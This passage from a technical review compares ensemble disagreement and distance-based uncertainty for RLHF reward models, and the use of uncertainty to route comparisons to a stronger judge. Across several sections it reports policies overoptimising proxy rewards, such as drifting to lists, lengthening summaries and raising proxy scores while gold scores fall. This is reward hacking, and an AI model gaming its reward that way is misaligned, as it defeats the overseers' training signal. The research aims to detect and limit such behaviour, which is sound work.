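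In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score never declined under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule. Under the mean rule, it declined only with noisy labels. The ensemble rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, although the paper's abstract gives the larger figure as 70%.

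Under reinforcement learning, penalising disagreement slowed the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing the policy's final score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final score substantially.

During reinforcement learning on the mean score, the variance between members nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When the policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted score with noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. A policy that isn't penalized for disagreement therefore moves towards responses on which the members disagree, and steering it away from them improves the gold score. This is good evidence that some of the errors a policy exploits are specific to individual members.

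Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and found less benefit from penalising disagreement. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a larger reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary response from the supervised policy. The ensembles used the mean score of five 3-billion-parameter reward models.

| Task | Average single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
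|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

On summaries, the best ensemble's win rate was 90.0% using the mean of its members' scores, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation, and 88.3% using the lowest score. Penalising disagreement helped slightly with the smallest reward models on this task, but in general the mean did as well as any other rule. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from averaging out individual members' errors rather than from penalising disagreement.

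Selection pressure may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL of about 3.2 and best-of-12,500 to about 8.4, so Coste and colleagues gave the policy far more chances to find a response that one member badly overrates. Their gold-model design also excludes the biases that human labellers pass on to every reward model, which are one source of shared error.

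Afrin and Shihab tried six rules for combining the scores of five reward models on school mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. Each rule chose among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules each did so for 13. Only about 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the test could not have revealed a modest advantage for any rule.

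### Discarding the responses with most disagreement

A more direct test is to drop the responses on which members disagree and check whether accuracy rises on the rest. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* with an ensemble of three 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Each member predicts a mean and a variance for several attributes of a response, such as its helpfulness. They measured disagreement as the largest difference between any two members' scores.

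They scored responses to 2,000 held-out prompts and discarded those on which the ensemble's members disagreed by more than a threshold. Predictions for the remaining responses were more accurate, but they plot the gain as a curve and don't list the values. Filtering by the variance that a single model predicted for its own score also raised accuracy. The members' disagreement was informative even though the ensemble had little diversity, since all of them started from the same existing reward model and not just the same language model.

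A rise in accuracy after filtering is a weak test, though, because most of the errors can remain. In the earlier estimate for two summarisation models from different pretraining runs, discarding the 21.9% of pairs on which they disagree would raise accuracy from 71.4% to 77.4%, but 62% of the recorded errors would remain. Lou and colleagues also did not compare disagreement with the margin, which needs only one model and might have worked equally well.

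The paper also reports that the members disagree much more on unfamiliar inputs, for which it uses arithmetic, than on examples from the training data. It lists three arithmetic examples, all with correct answers, such as 1,426,892 for the product of 233 and 6,124. The result shows that disagreement can detect a very large shift from the training data, but not whether the members disagree where they rank answers wrongly, because a single correct answer gives them nothing to rank.

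Their experiments on training a policy found larger effects. In one, a policy trained without an uncertainty filter did much worse than one trained on the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty. These experiments used the variance predicted by a single model, so they are not evidence about ensembles.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors by comparing the outputs of trained policies with the preference data. In helpful dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer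 numbers. The same changes appeared in policies trained against individual members, so combining the members did not prevent them.

Using an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 and rescored the policy's outputs with the larger reward model. The average score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for those trained on the ensemble's mean. Overoptimisation may be worse than these scores show, because the larger model was trained on the same preference data and could share the ensemble's errors. Scores from a prompted language model not trained on those data showed more overoptimisation.

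They attribute this to distance from the training data. They note that earlier work found ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a reward model's margin is close to zero, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy's outputs away from the boundary, into regions where "all reward models erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". They expect the same problem with other uncertainty estimates that don't account for distance, and recommend research on methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data.

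Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic when disagreement is measured as the variance of predicted probabilities, as in the work of Gleave and Irving. A small spread s in the members' score gaps becomes a spread of about p(1 − p)s in their probabilities, where p is the probability at the average gap. This factor is 0.25 when the average gap is zero and about 0.018 when it is 4, so the same spread in scores produces a spread in probabilities about fourteen times smaller on the pair with the larger gap. Disagreement measured this way partly duplicates the margin, and it is lowest on the pairs that the model ranks most confidently.

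Distance would probably detect some of the shared errors and miss others. A summary twice the usual length is likely to be far from most training summaries. List answers, however, may have been common in the dialogue training data, which had about 22,000 pairs of responses. If 8% of those responses were lists, the reward models were trained on roughly 3,500 lists, and many of the policy's lists would have close neighbours among them. Only the policy's overall share of lists would be unusual. Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure distance for either kind of output.

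## Distance and ensemble disagreement measured side by side

In *RewardUQ*, researchers at ETH Zurich built one type of reward model whose uncertainty comes from distance and three whose uncertainty comes from disagreement, and tested them all on the same labelled pairs.

### One distance method and three kinds of disagreement

Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u. These define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where the constant β scales the width.

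The distance method is a Bayesian linear head, a single linear layer trained on a frozen pretrained language model's embedding z of a prompt and response. Its uncertainty is the distance defined in the linear theory, $u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. The researchers tuned the penalty λ inside H, which came out at 0.001 for some base models and 0.1 for others. A response whose embedding lies one unit out in a direction that the training pairs don't cover would have an uncertainty of about 32 with the first value and 3 with the second.

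The head ensemble also uses a frozen language model, but trains 20 small neural networks on the model's embeddings. Each network has two layers of 128 units and its own random initialization. The mean of their scores is r and the standard deviation is u. With 20 heads, u has a sampling error of about 16%.

The third method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a network's original weights and trains a small correction to them. This takes much less memory than retraining the whole network. The researchers train eight of these corrections, each with its own linear head, so the ensemble members can have different embeddings.

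The fourth method starts from a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities define a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

Here π is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect rankings. The researchers estimate uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random 1% to 10% of the units in the last embedding. They compute the reward under 20 random choices of units and take the standard deviation.

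The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). Six of the ten base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 12 of the 30 combinations of base model and training set, they could therefore compare the distance head only with the head ensemble.

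### Counting confident rankings

The test used RewardBench. *RewardUQ* counts a ranking as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, that is, if

$$|r_1 - r_2| > \beta\,(u_1 + u_2).$$

Every ranking is then confident and true (CT), unconfident and true (UT), confident and false (CF) or unconfident and false (UF). With T for all true rankings and F for all false ones, the paper combines the counts into a ranking score:

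$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}.$$

At α = 0, the score is the share of true rankings that are confident minus the share of false rankings that are confident. In one of the paper's examples, 40 of a model's 100 true rankings and 2 of its 10 false rankings are confident, so it scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

This score has a simple relation to AUROC. If we treat every unconfident ranking as a predicted error and count ties as half, then

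$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{RS_0}{2}.$$

The example therefore has an AUROC of 0.60, on the border between "failing" and "poor" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. Because RS₀ doesn't depend on how many rankings are true overall, a model with 42, 63, 1 and 4 in the same four classes also scores 0.2, although it makes half as many errors. At α = 1, the score is the number of confident true rankings minus the number of confident false ones, divided by the number of pairs, which is about 0.35 in the first example. To account for both accuracy and confidence, the researchers used α = 0.2, which gives the first example a score of 0.33.

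### The distance head usually led

In *RewardUQ*, the distance head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The paper recommends neither, and its project page concludes that "No single method dominates."

Tuning may explain part of the exception. The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback and then trained it on the other two datasets as well. The head ensemble has 27 possible combinations of settings (three settings with three options each), while the distance head has nine combinations. The ensemble may therefore have gained more from tuning on UltraFeedback and lost more of that gain on the other datasets. The researchers did not test this.

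The choice of base model mattered more than the choice between distance and disagreement. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen 3 model. The improvement was particularly large for the distance head, which produced more correct rankings and more confident correct ones. When they started from Qwen 3, both methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network to the preference data.

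One likely reason is that a reward model's embedding was trained to support a linear score, so a new linear head mostly has to recover the right direction. A general language model's embedding may not separate good responses from bad ones along any single direction. This limits the argument of Zhang and colleagues that most of a reward model's unreliability lies in its last layer.

The Skywork results are the most favourable for distance, but they come from a set-up that measures it from only a small part of the relevant training data. The reference set H contains only the pairs that trained the new head, 0.2% to 1% as many as had trained the Skywork models. A response can be far from all these UltraFeedback pairs and still resemble thousands of pairs that shaped the embedding. The distance therefore indicates where the new head lacks data, but not where the whole reward model does.

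Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

The methods differed little in calibration, with the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies generally below 0.10 for all of them. To assess the intervals, *RewardUQ* converts the largest and smallest plausible score gaps into upper and lower bounds on the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and penalises an upper bound that is too low or a lower bound that is too high. This error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A low error is weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates, because bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have zero error.

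### Accuracy, margins and interval widths in the ranking score

A method can get a higher ranking score without being better at predicting errors. Suppose we shrink every interval in the first example to zero width. All 110 rankings become confident, so the intervals no longer indicate which are wrong. RS₀ falls from 0.2 to zero, as it should, but the score at α = 0.2 rises from 0.33 to 100/102 − 10/30, or about 0.65. The researchers partly guarded against this by rejecting settings with poorly calibrated bounds during tuning. Still, some of the differences in their results must come from accuracy and interval width. The Skywork models, for example, raised accuracy as well as confidence.

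The paper reports the ranking score only at α = 0.2. Setting α = 0 would remove the direct credit for accuracy, but the paper plots the rates needed to calculate that score without listing their values, so there is no exact published figure for how well each method's confidence separated true rankings from false ones.

Even RS₀ would not isolate the effect of distance, because a ranking can be confident just because its margin is large. For example, a reward model might give every response the same uncertainty. If we sort 900 pairs by margin into three equal groups, we might find 30 errors in the group with the largest margins, 60 in the middle group and 120 in the group with the smallest margins. If β is such that only the first group counts as confident, RS₀ is 0.25. If narrower intervals make the second group confident too, it is 0.31. Both scores reflect only the margins, since the uncertainty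 is the same for every response. None of the four methods uses a fixed-width interval, which would have been a useful baseline.

This example also shows that the score depends on β, which the researchers set to 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but to 0.5 for the distance head. The standard deviations that β multiplies are not equivalent either. The distance head omits the weights p(1 − p) from H, and these are never more than 0.25. In well-covered directions, u is therefore at most half the posterior standard deviation, and the interval extends at most a quarter of a standard deviation on each side. Computing AUROC from the ratio of margin to uncertainty would avoid the problem, since multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant does not change the order of the pairs.

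A separate weakness is that each interval is computed for a single response, not for a pair. Suppose three heads score one response 1, 2 and 3, respectively, and another 0, 1 and 2. Every head scores the first response one point higher, so the heads agree completely about the pair. But each response's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so with β = 2 the intervals run from 0 to 4 and from −1 to 3. Because these overlap, *RewardUQ* counts the ranking as unconfident.

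The distance head has the same problem. With β = 0.5, it would be confident about the earlier pair at (3, 10) and (2, 10) only if the scores differed by more than 7.1, although the uncertainty of the difference is 0.10. This could happen often, because the part of an embedding that reflects the prompt is similar for both responses. That part mostly cancels out of the training differences, so H contains little information about it and u can be large there. An unfamiliar prompt could therefore make many rankings unconfident without making them less accurate. The distance head might do better if it used the difference between the embeddings.

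The loss term that pulls the head ensemble's scores towards zero gives it some protection. The paper describes this centring as crucial, yet tuning set its weight to zero for three of the ten base models. Users of the *RewardUQ* code can't correct for any of this from the output alone, because the models return only a score, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. The uncertainty of the gap between two scores also depends on how their errors are related.

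Averaging over the benchmark can make a method look better at finding individual errors than it is. The researchers calculate the rates separately in RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), average them across the categories and compute the ranking score from the averages. Take just two categories, and let a model be 95% accurate and always confident in one, and 60% accurate and never confident in the other. Its confidence says nothing about which rankings are wrong within either category. The averaged rates nevertheless give

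$$RS_0 = \frac{0.475}{0.775} - \frac{0.025}{0.225} \approx 0.50,$$

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75. That would be useful for deciding which category to send to human reviewers, but it would not help them choose among pairs in the harder category. Distance could easily produce this pattern if some categories resemble the training data more than others.

The distance head and the head ensemble can also rank the same pair differently, since only one of them is linear. Comparing their scores therefore mixes the quality of the rankings with the quality of the uncertainties. A cleaner experiment would record the errors of one fixed reward model and compute three predictors for each pair: the distance $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$ of the embedding difference, the standard deviation of the score gap across an ensemble, and the reward model's margin. An AUROC for each would show which predicts mis-rankings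 best, and fitting all three together would show whether distance adds anything to the other two.

The researchers trained no policies against their reward models, because they wanted to assess the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. That is sensible, but it may put distance at a disadvantage, given the earlier argument about selection, because nobody chose the benchmark responses for their high scores.

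### Which signal follows the reward gap during training

Zhang and colleagues tested both signals on responses from a policy in training, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data and the Reddit summarisation data. Their gold reward models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxies were LLaMA models with 7 billion. The gold model's scores determined the probability of each training label, and they also mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. The proxies were 69% accurate on held-out dialogue pairs and 76% accurate on summaries.

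They then trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps and no KL penalty, to cause severe overoptimisation. Every ten steps they recorded the gold reward, the proxy reward and three measures of uncertainty for the policy's responses. The first was their single-response version of the distance, computed from the proxy's last-layer embeddings. Training on the preference data had changed these embeddings, unlike those of the frozen models at ETH Zurich. The other two were the variances of the scores within two ensembles of three models each, one with 7 billion parameters per model and the other with 3 billion.

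On both datasets, the distance rose as the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward widened. The smaller ensemble's disagreement tracked this gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise consistently as the gap widened. Increasing that ensemble from three members to five did not help.

This result shows only that distance did better than a particular ensemble, not that it is better than disagreement in general. Zhang and colleagues chose 3-billion-parameter models so that the whole ensemble would be about the size of the single 7-billion-parameter proxy, and they suggest that these models were too small to learn the preferences well. The plotted gap also appears to be the larger proxy's, in which case the small ensemble was used to predict another model's errors. They included an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models for completeness and do not claim that distance did better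 than that ensemble. The smaller ensemble is the relevant comparison for a developer with a fixed amount of memory, but the larger one would be a fairer test of whether distance or disagreement contains more information about error.

A shared trend over training could also produce much of the correlation. The policy drifts further from its starting point as training continues, and both the distance and the reward gap grow with that drift. The number of training steps would also correlate strongly with a gap that kept growing, but it can't identify the bad responses in a batch because it is the same for every response.

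Suppose distance and the reward gap are unrelated among the responses at any one step, but both drift upwards over training. If half of the variance in each comes from the drift, the correlation across all responses is 0.5. If we first average over 64 responses at each step, it is about 0.98. The averages can therefore correlate almost perfectly even when distance can't identify individual errors. Testing whether it can would require correlating distance with the gap among responses from the same step, preferably to the same prompt. The paper also measures the difference between two rewards, which can grow without any change in the rankings.

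### Using the two signals to train a policy

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained the reward models on human preference labels and compared the resulting policies. In one version, they reduced the reward for each response by a penalty based on the response's distance, and in another they based the penalty on disagreement among the three 3-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it declared a tie or contradicted itself, three human annotators judged the pair.

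The paper also proposes a different way to use distance, called adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO). An ordinary penalty in effect assumes the worst plausible reward parameters separately for every response. AdvPO assumes the worst single set of parameters for all the responses together. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some acceptable reference responses. Then AdvPO's penalty is

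$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g},$$

where M is the matrix built from single training embeddings and b sets how large an error in the parameters to allow for. Opposite deviations can cancel. If M has diagonal entries of 101 and 2, responses at (0, 1) and (0, −1) each have a distance of 0.71, but their average is zero. With a reference average of zero as well, AdvPO would not penalise the policy for writing them in equal numbers. Subtracting the reference average also removes whatever the two sets of responses have in common, much as taking differences does in H.

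The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the first policy's response won and lost. Nearly all the remaining cases were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, 200 prompts: won / lost | Summaries, 100 prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty against ordinary PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Distance penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO against distance penalty | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
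| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The second row comes closest to a direct comparison of distance and disagreement, because both policies used the same kind of penalty. On summaries, the distance penalty had a clear advantage, though this may again be because the ensemble's members were smaller. On dialogue, the distance penalty won 79 times and lost 62 times. That result could easily be chance, since a gap at least this large would occur in about 18% of such tests if the two policies were equally good.

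How distance was used mattered about as much as using distance instead of ensemble disagreement. On summaries, AdvPO's win rate was 37 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the ordinary distance penalty, which led the ensemble penalty by 38 points. But much of AdvPO's advantage there seems to come from the reference responses, since it led a version without them by 57 points. When ordinary PPO also received reference responses, AdvPO led it by 16 points on summaries and about 10 on dialogue.

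These policy results are only indirect evidence that distance predicts reward-model error. A distance penalty can improve a policy by keeping it close to familiar responses, even if distance does not identify which responses the reward model mis-scores. The KL penalty already used in these runs, with a coefficient of 0.05, has a similar effect. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could shuffle the distance penalties among the responses at each training step. The average penalty would stay the same, but larger penalties would no longer be tied to less familiar responses.

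*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a later paper, tested more directly whether low uncertainty goes with accurate scores. On three preference datasets, it compared its own method with dropout, deep ensembles and methods that construct prediction intervals with a nominal error rate of 10%. Predictions were generally more reliable on the least uncertain samples than on randomly selected ones, though the gains varied across datasets and metrics. The paper's own method performed best. None of the baselines measures distance from the training data, so the comparison cannot show whether distance would have found errors that the ensembles missed.

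## Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

A developer who can use a stronger judge for only some comparisons has to decide which ones to send. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent the pairs farthest from the reward model's training data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset.

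The reward model reads a prompt and both responses together and returns one number, the estimated difference in reward. This removes the arbitrary constant in single-response scores. It also gives each pair a single embedding, so there is no need to combine two distances into one.

### A network built to register distance

The distance score comes from the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They point out that an ordinary output layer's confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the decision boundary, not from the training data. SNGP changes both the embedding and the output layer.

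The change to the embedding is meant to keep different inputs apart. Modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, so that a block turns x into x + g(x). Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1. One block can then shrink that distance to no less than 1 − α times its original size. For B blocks in a row,

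$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where h(x) is the embedding. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on α. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if that factor is too large. The guarantee is loose, since with twelve blocks and α = 0.5 a distance could still shrink to 1/4,096 of its original size.

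Xu and colleagues normalise only one linear layer, in the last block, and set its limit to 1. The guarantee requires a limit on every block, and a limit of 1 makes the lower bound zero anyway, so their network could map quite different pairs to nearly the same embedding. Spectral normalisation did help in the original experiments, where Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a text-encoding network, to recognise requests to a chatbot. The AUROC for detecting requests outside the chatbot's scope was 0.897 for an ordinary network, 0.941 with only the new output layer and 0.969 with spectral normalisation as well.

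The new output layer is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. An exact calculation would be too expensive, so SNGP approximates it with D random features:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b), \qquad \phi(h)^\top\phi(h') \approx e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}.$$

The entries of W and b are random and stay fixed during training, and Xu and colleagues use 4,096 features. The inner product of two feature vectors is about 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 for embeddings one unit apart and 0.01 for embeddings three units apart. The reward difference is $g = \phi^\top\beta$, where training determines β. The output layer is therefore linear in the random features and closely related to the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*.

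After training, one more pass through the data gives the covariance matrix Σ and the uncertainty u:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins in training pair i, τ is 0.001 and λ is 10. When a new pair lies close to many training pairs, $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is small and u is near 1, but u approaches its ceiling of about 100 when the pair is far from all of them and its features are nearly orthogonal to theirs. Moving far in any direction adds a lot of uncertainty with these features because the similarity to every training pair falls, whereas with the linear head, moving far along a well-covered direction adds little.

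The reward model's final output is g/u, so unfamiliarity also shrinks the margin. To reduce the effect of response order, the researchers evaluate each pair in both orders and average the two uncertainties. If the average exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's.

### How unfamiliar the benchmark pairs were

Xu and colleagues report higher average uncertainty on two benchmarks, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs), than on either the training pairs or the 352 validation pairs. They plot the averages on an axis from 1.20 to 1.40 but don't list the values. RM-Bench tests whether a model can tell better content from more attractive style.

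On both benchmarks, about 2% of pairs had an uncertainty above 1.45 and between 42% and 44% had one above 1.30, so the median was a little below 1.30. These values are far below the maximum of 100. By the formula, a pair would have an uncertainty of 1.45 if the training set contained about 36 exact copies of it, all near-ties. By this measure, few of the benchmark pairs are far from the training data. Their texts may be similar to the training texts, or the network may have moved different texts close together, which the partial normalisation allows.

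Small differences in uncertainty still carried information about errors. On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues give rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. The paper's p-values are so small that the correlations must be across individual pairs, not groups of pairs. For an error rate e, a rank correlation of size r corresponds to

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac12 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{12\,e(1-e)}},$$

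which gives about 0.68 for RewardBench and 0.64 for RM-Bench. Both are "poor" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, but they are clearly better than guessing. They are among the most direct evidence that distance says something about which single comparisons a reward model gets wrong.

### Accuracy gained per judge call

The researchers compared their router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four categories of each benchmark.

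| Threshold | RewardBench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.45 | 58 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 242 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 1.40 | 274 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1,285 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 719 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 3,188 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 1,270 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 5,270 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
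| All sent | 2,985 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 11,943 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, a budget of 719 calls to the stronger judge covers 24.1% of the pairs. With that budget, routing by uncertainty raised accuracy by 3.3 points. If the category average is treated as an average over all pairs, that is about 99 more correct rankings, or 14 per 100 calls. Random routing raised accuracy by 0.9 points, or about 4 more correct rankings per 100 calls. Sending every pair gains 5.0 points, so random routing should add 5 per 100 calls on average, and this draw was slightly unlucky. Routing by uncertainty added nearly three times as many correct rankings per call as random routing would on average.

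The same arithmetic gives the gain within each band of uncertainty, in extra correct rankings per 100 calls.

| Uncertainty of the pairs sent | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.45 | 36 | 35 |
| 1.40 to 1.45 | 17 | 33 |
| 1.35 to 1.40 | 9 | 31 |
| 1.30 to 1.35 | 5 | 30 |
| Below 1.30 | 1 | 11 |
| Any pair, at random | 5 | 20 |

On RewardBench, the value of a call to the stronger judge falls steadily as uncertainty falls. On RM-Bench, the value is nearly constant for uncertainty scores above 1.30 and drops only below that. The score therefore separated RM-Bench pairs into two broad groups but did little to rank pairs within the more uncertain group.

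Those two groups may largely correspond to subject categories. The reward model was already 91.2% accurate on RM-Bench's safety pairs, compared with 92.0% for the judge, but it was far behind the judge on mathematics and code. If a third of the pairs are safety pairs, a router that never sent those to the judge and chose at random among the rest would reach about 76.0% accuracy with 3,188 calls. Random routing reached 73.5% and routing by uncertainty reached 76.6%. Xu and colleagues do not report how many calls went to each category, so most of uncertainty routing's advantage on RM-Bench could come from separating pairs by subject.

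Category alone can't explain the results on RewardBench. With 1,270 calls to the judge, accuracy on ordinary chat was 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone. Sending chat pairs to the judge at random would not be expected to beat both. The score must have picked out some chat pairs that the judge ranked correctly and the reward model did not, though the improvement amounts to only a handful of pairs.

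Comparing results at an equal number of calls also somewhat overstates the router's advantage, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. With 719 calls chosen by uncertainty, the total running time was 540 seconds. Random routing made 1,270 calls in 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. The router's advantage is 1.5 points at equal running time, compared with 2.4 at an equal number of calls.

### The judge has to be right where the reward model is wrong

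Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for passing an input to a second, costlier model. The rule is to pass it on when

$$P(\text{second model correct}) - P(\text{first model correct}) > c,$$

where c is the cost of the call. The first model's chance of error is enough to order the inputs if, for example, the second model is equally accurate on all of them. It can give a bad order if the second model is a specialist.

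DeepSeek-R1, the judge, was 76.8% accurate on RM-Bench's chat pairs and 95.7% accurate on its mathematics pairs. The reward model's error rates were closer, at 33% on chat and 40% on mathematics. Sending 100 random pairs to the judge would therefore gain about 10 correct rankings on chat and 36 on mathematics. A score that merely favoured mathematics would produce large gains and so look like a good predictor of reward-model error. The paper does not report the review-budget measure, the share of the reward model's errors among the pairs sent, which would not depend on the judge's accuracy.

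### Training a policy on the routed verdicts

Xu and colleagues also used the router during reinforcement learning. The policy wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt. The training algorithm, RLOO, needs only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the pairwise model could provide them directly. A judge's verdict counted as a difference of 2 in favour of the better response, or 0 for a tie.

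Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores answers out of ten.

| Routing | Pairs sent | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
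| Random | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| Uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| Uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to a better judge even appeared to lower the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points. Either chance can produce differences that large, or the judge's coarse verdicts disturb training. These results agree with the benchmark results but add little to them.

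Only 9.0% of the policy's pairs were uncertain enough to be sent (above 1.30), compared with more than 42% of the benchmark pairs. By this measure, the policy's responses were generally more familiar than the benchmark's, so the experiment tested the router under only a mild shift.

### Margin and disagreement as rival routers

Random choice is a weak baseline, because almost any sign that a pair is difficult should beat it. Xu and colleagues did not test routing by the margin or by ensemble disagreement. They chose SNGP over ensembles because it needs only one model and one pass per input, and they left other uncertainty methods to future work.

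They say they prefer distance to the margin because a stronger judge cannot help much with near-ties. Jitkrittum and colleagues likewise note that noisy labels can make a confidence-based rule waste calls on inputs where neither model can do better than chance.

Routing by confidence has worked well in some settings. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used the margins of a fast judge, Kev-4B, to choose which pairs to escalate, and also escalated every pair on which the judge changed its choice when the responses were swapped. This beat escalating the same share of pairs at random by 1.5 to 5 points. The distance router had a similar advantage of 1.6 to 4.8 points once it escalated at least 9% of pairs, though the models and most of the test data were different. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cascade based on the first judge's confidence escalated 65% of the response pairs in another dataset, JudgeBench.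 Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 92.2%, compared with an expected 88.9% or so for random escalation at the same rate.

The margin can also be a very poor guide to which prompts to route. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how well several signals predicted the gain from routing a prompt. The margin's correlation with the gain was 0.01. Routing by margin captured 5% of the optimal gain, while routing by the width of the judge's stated confidence intervals captured 26%.

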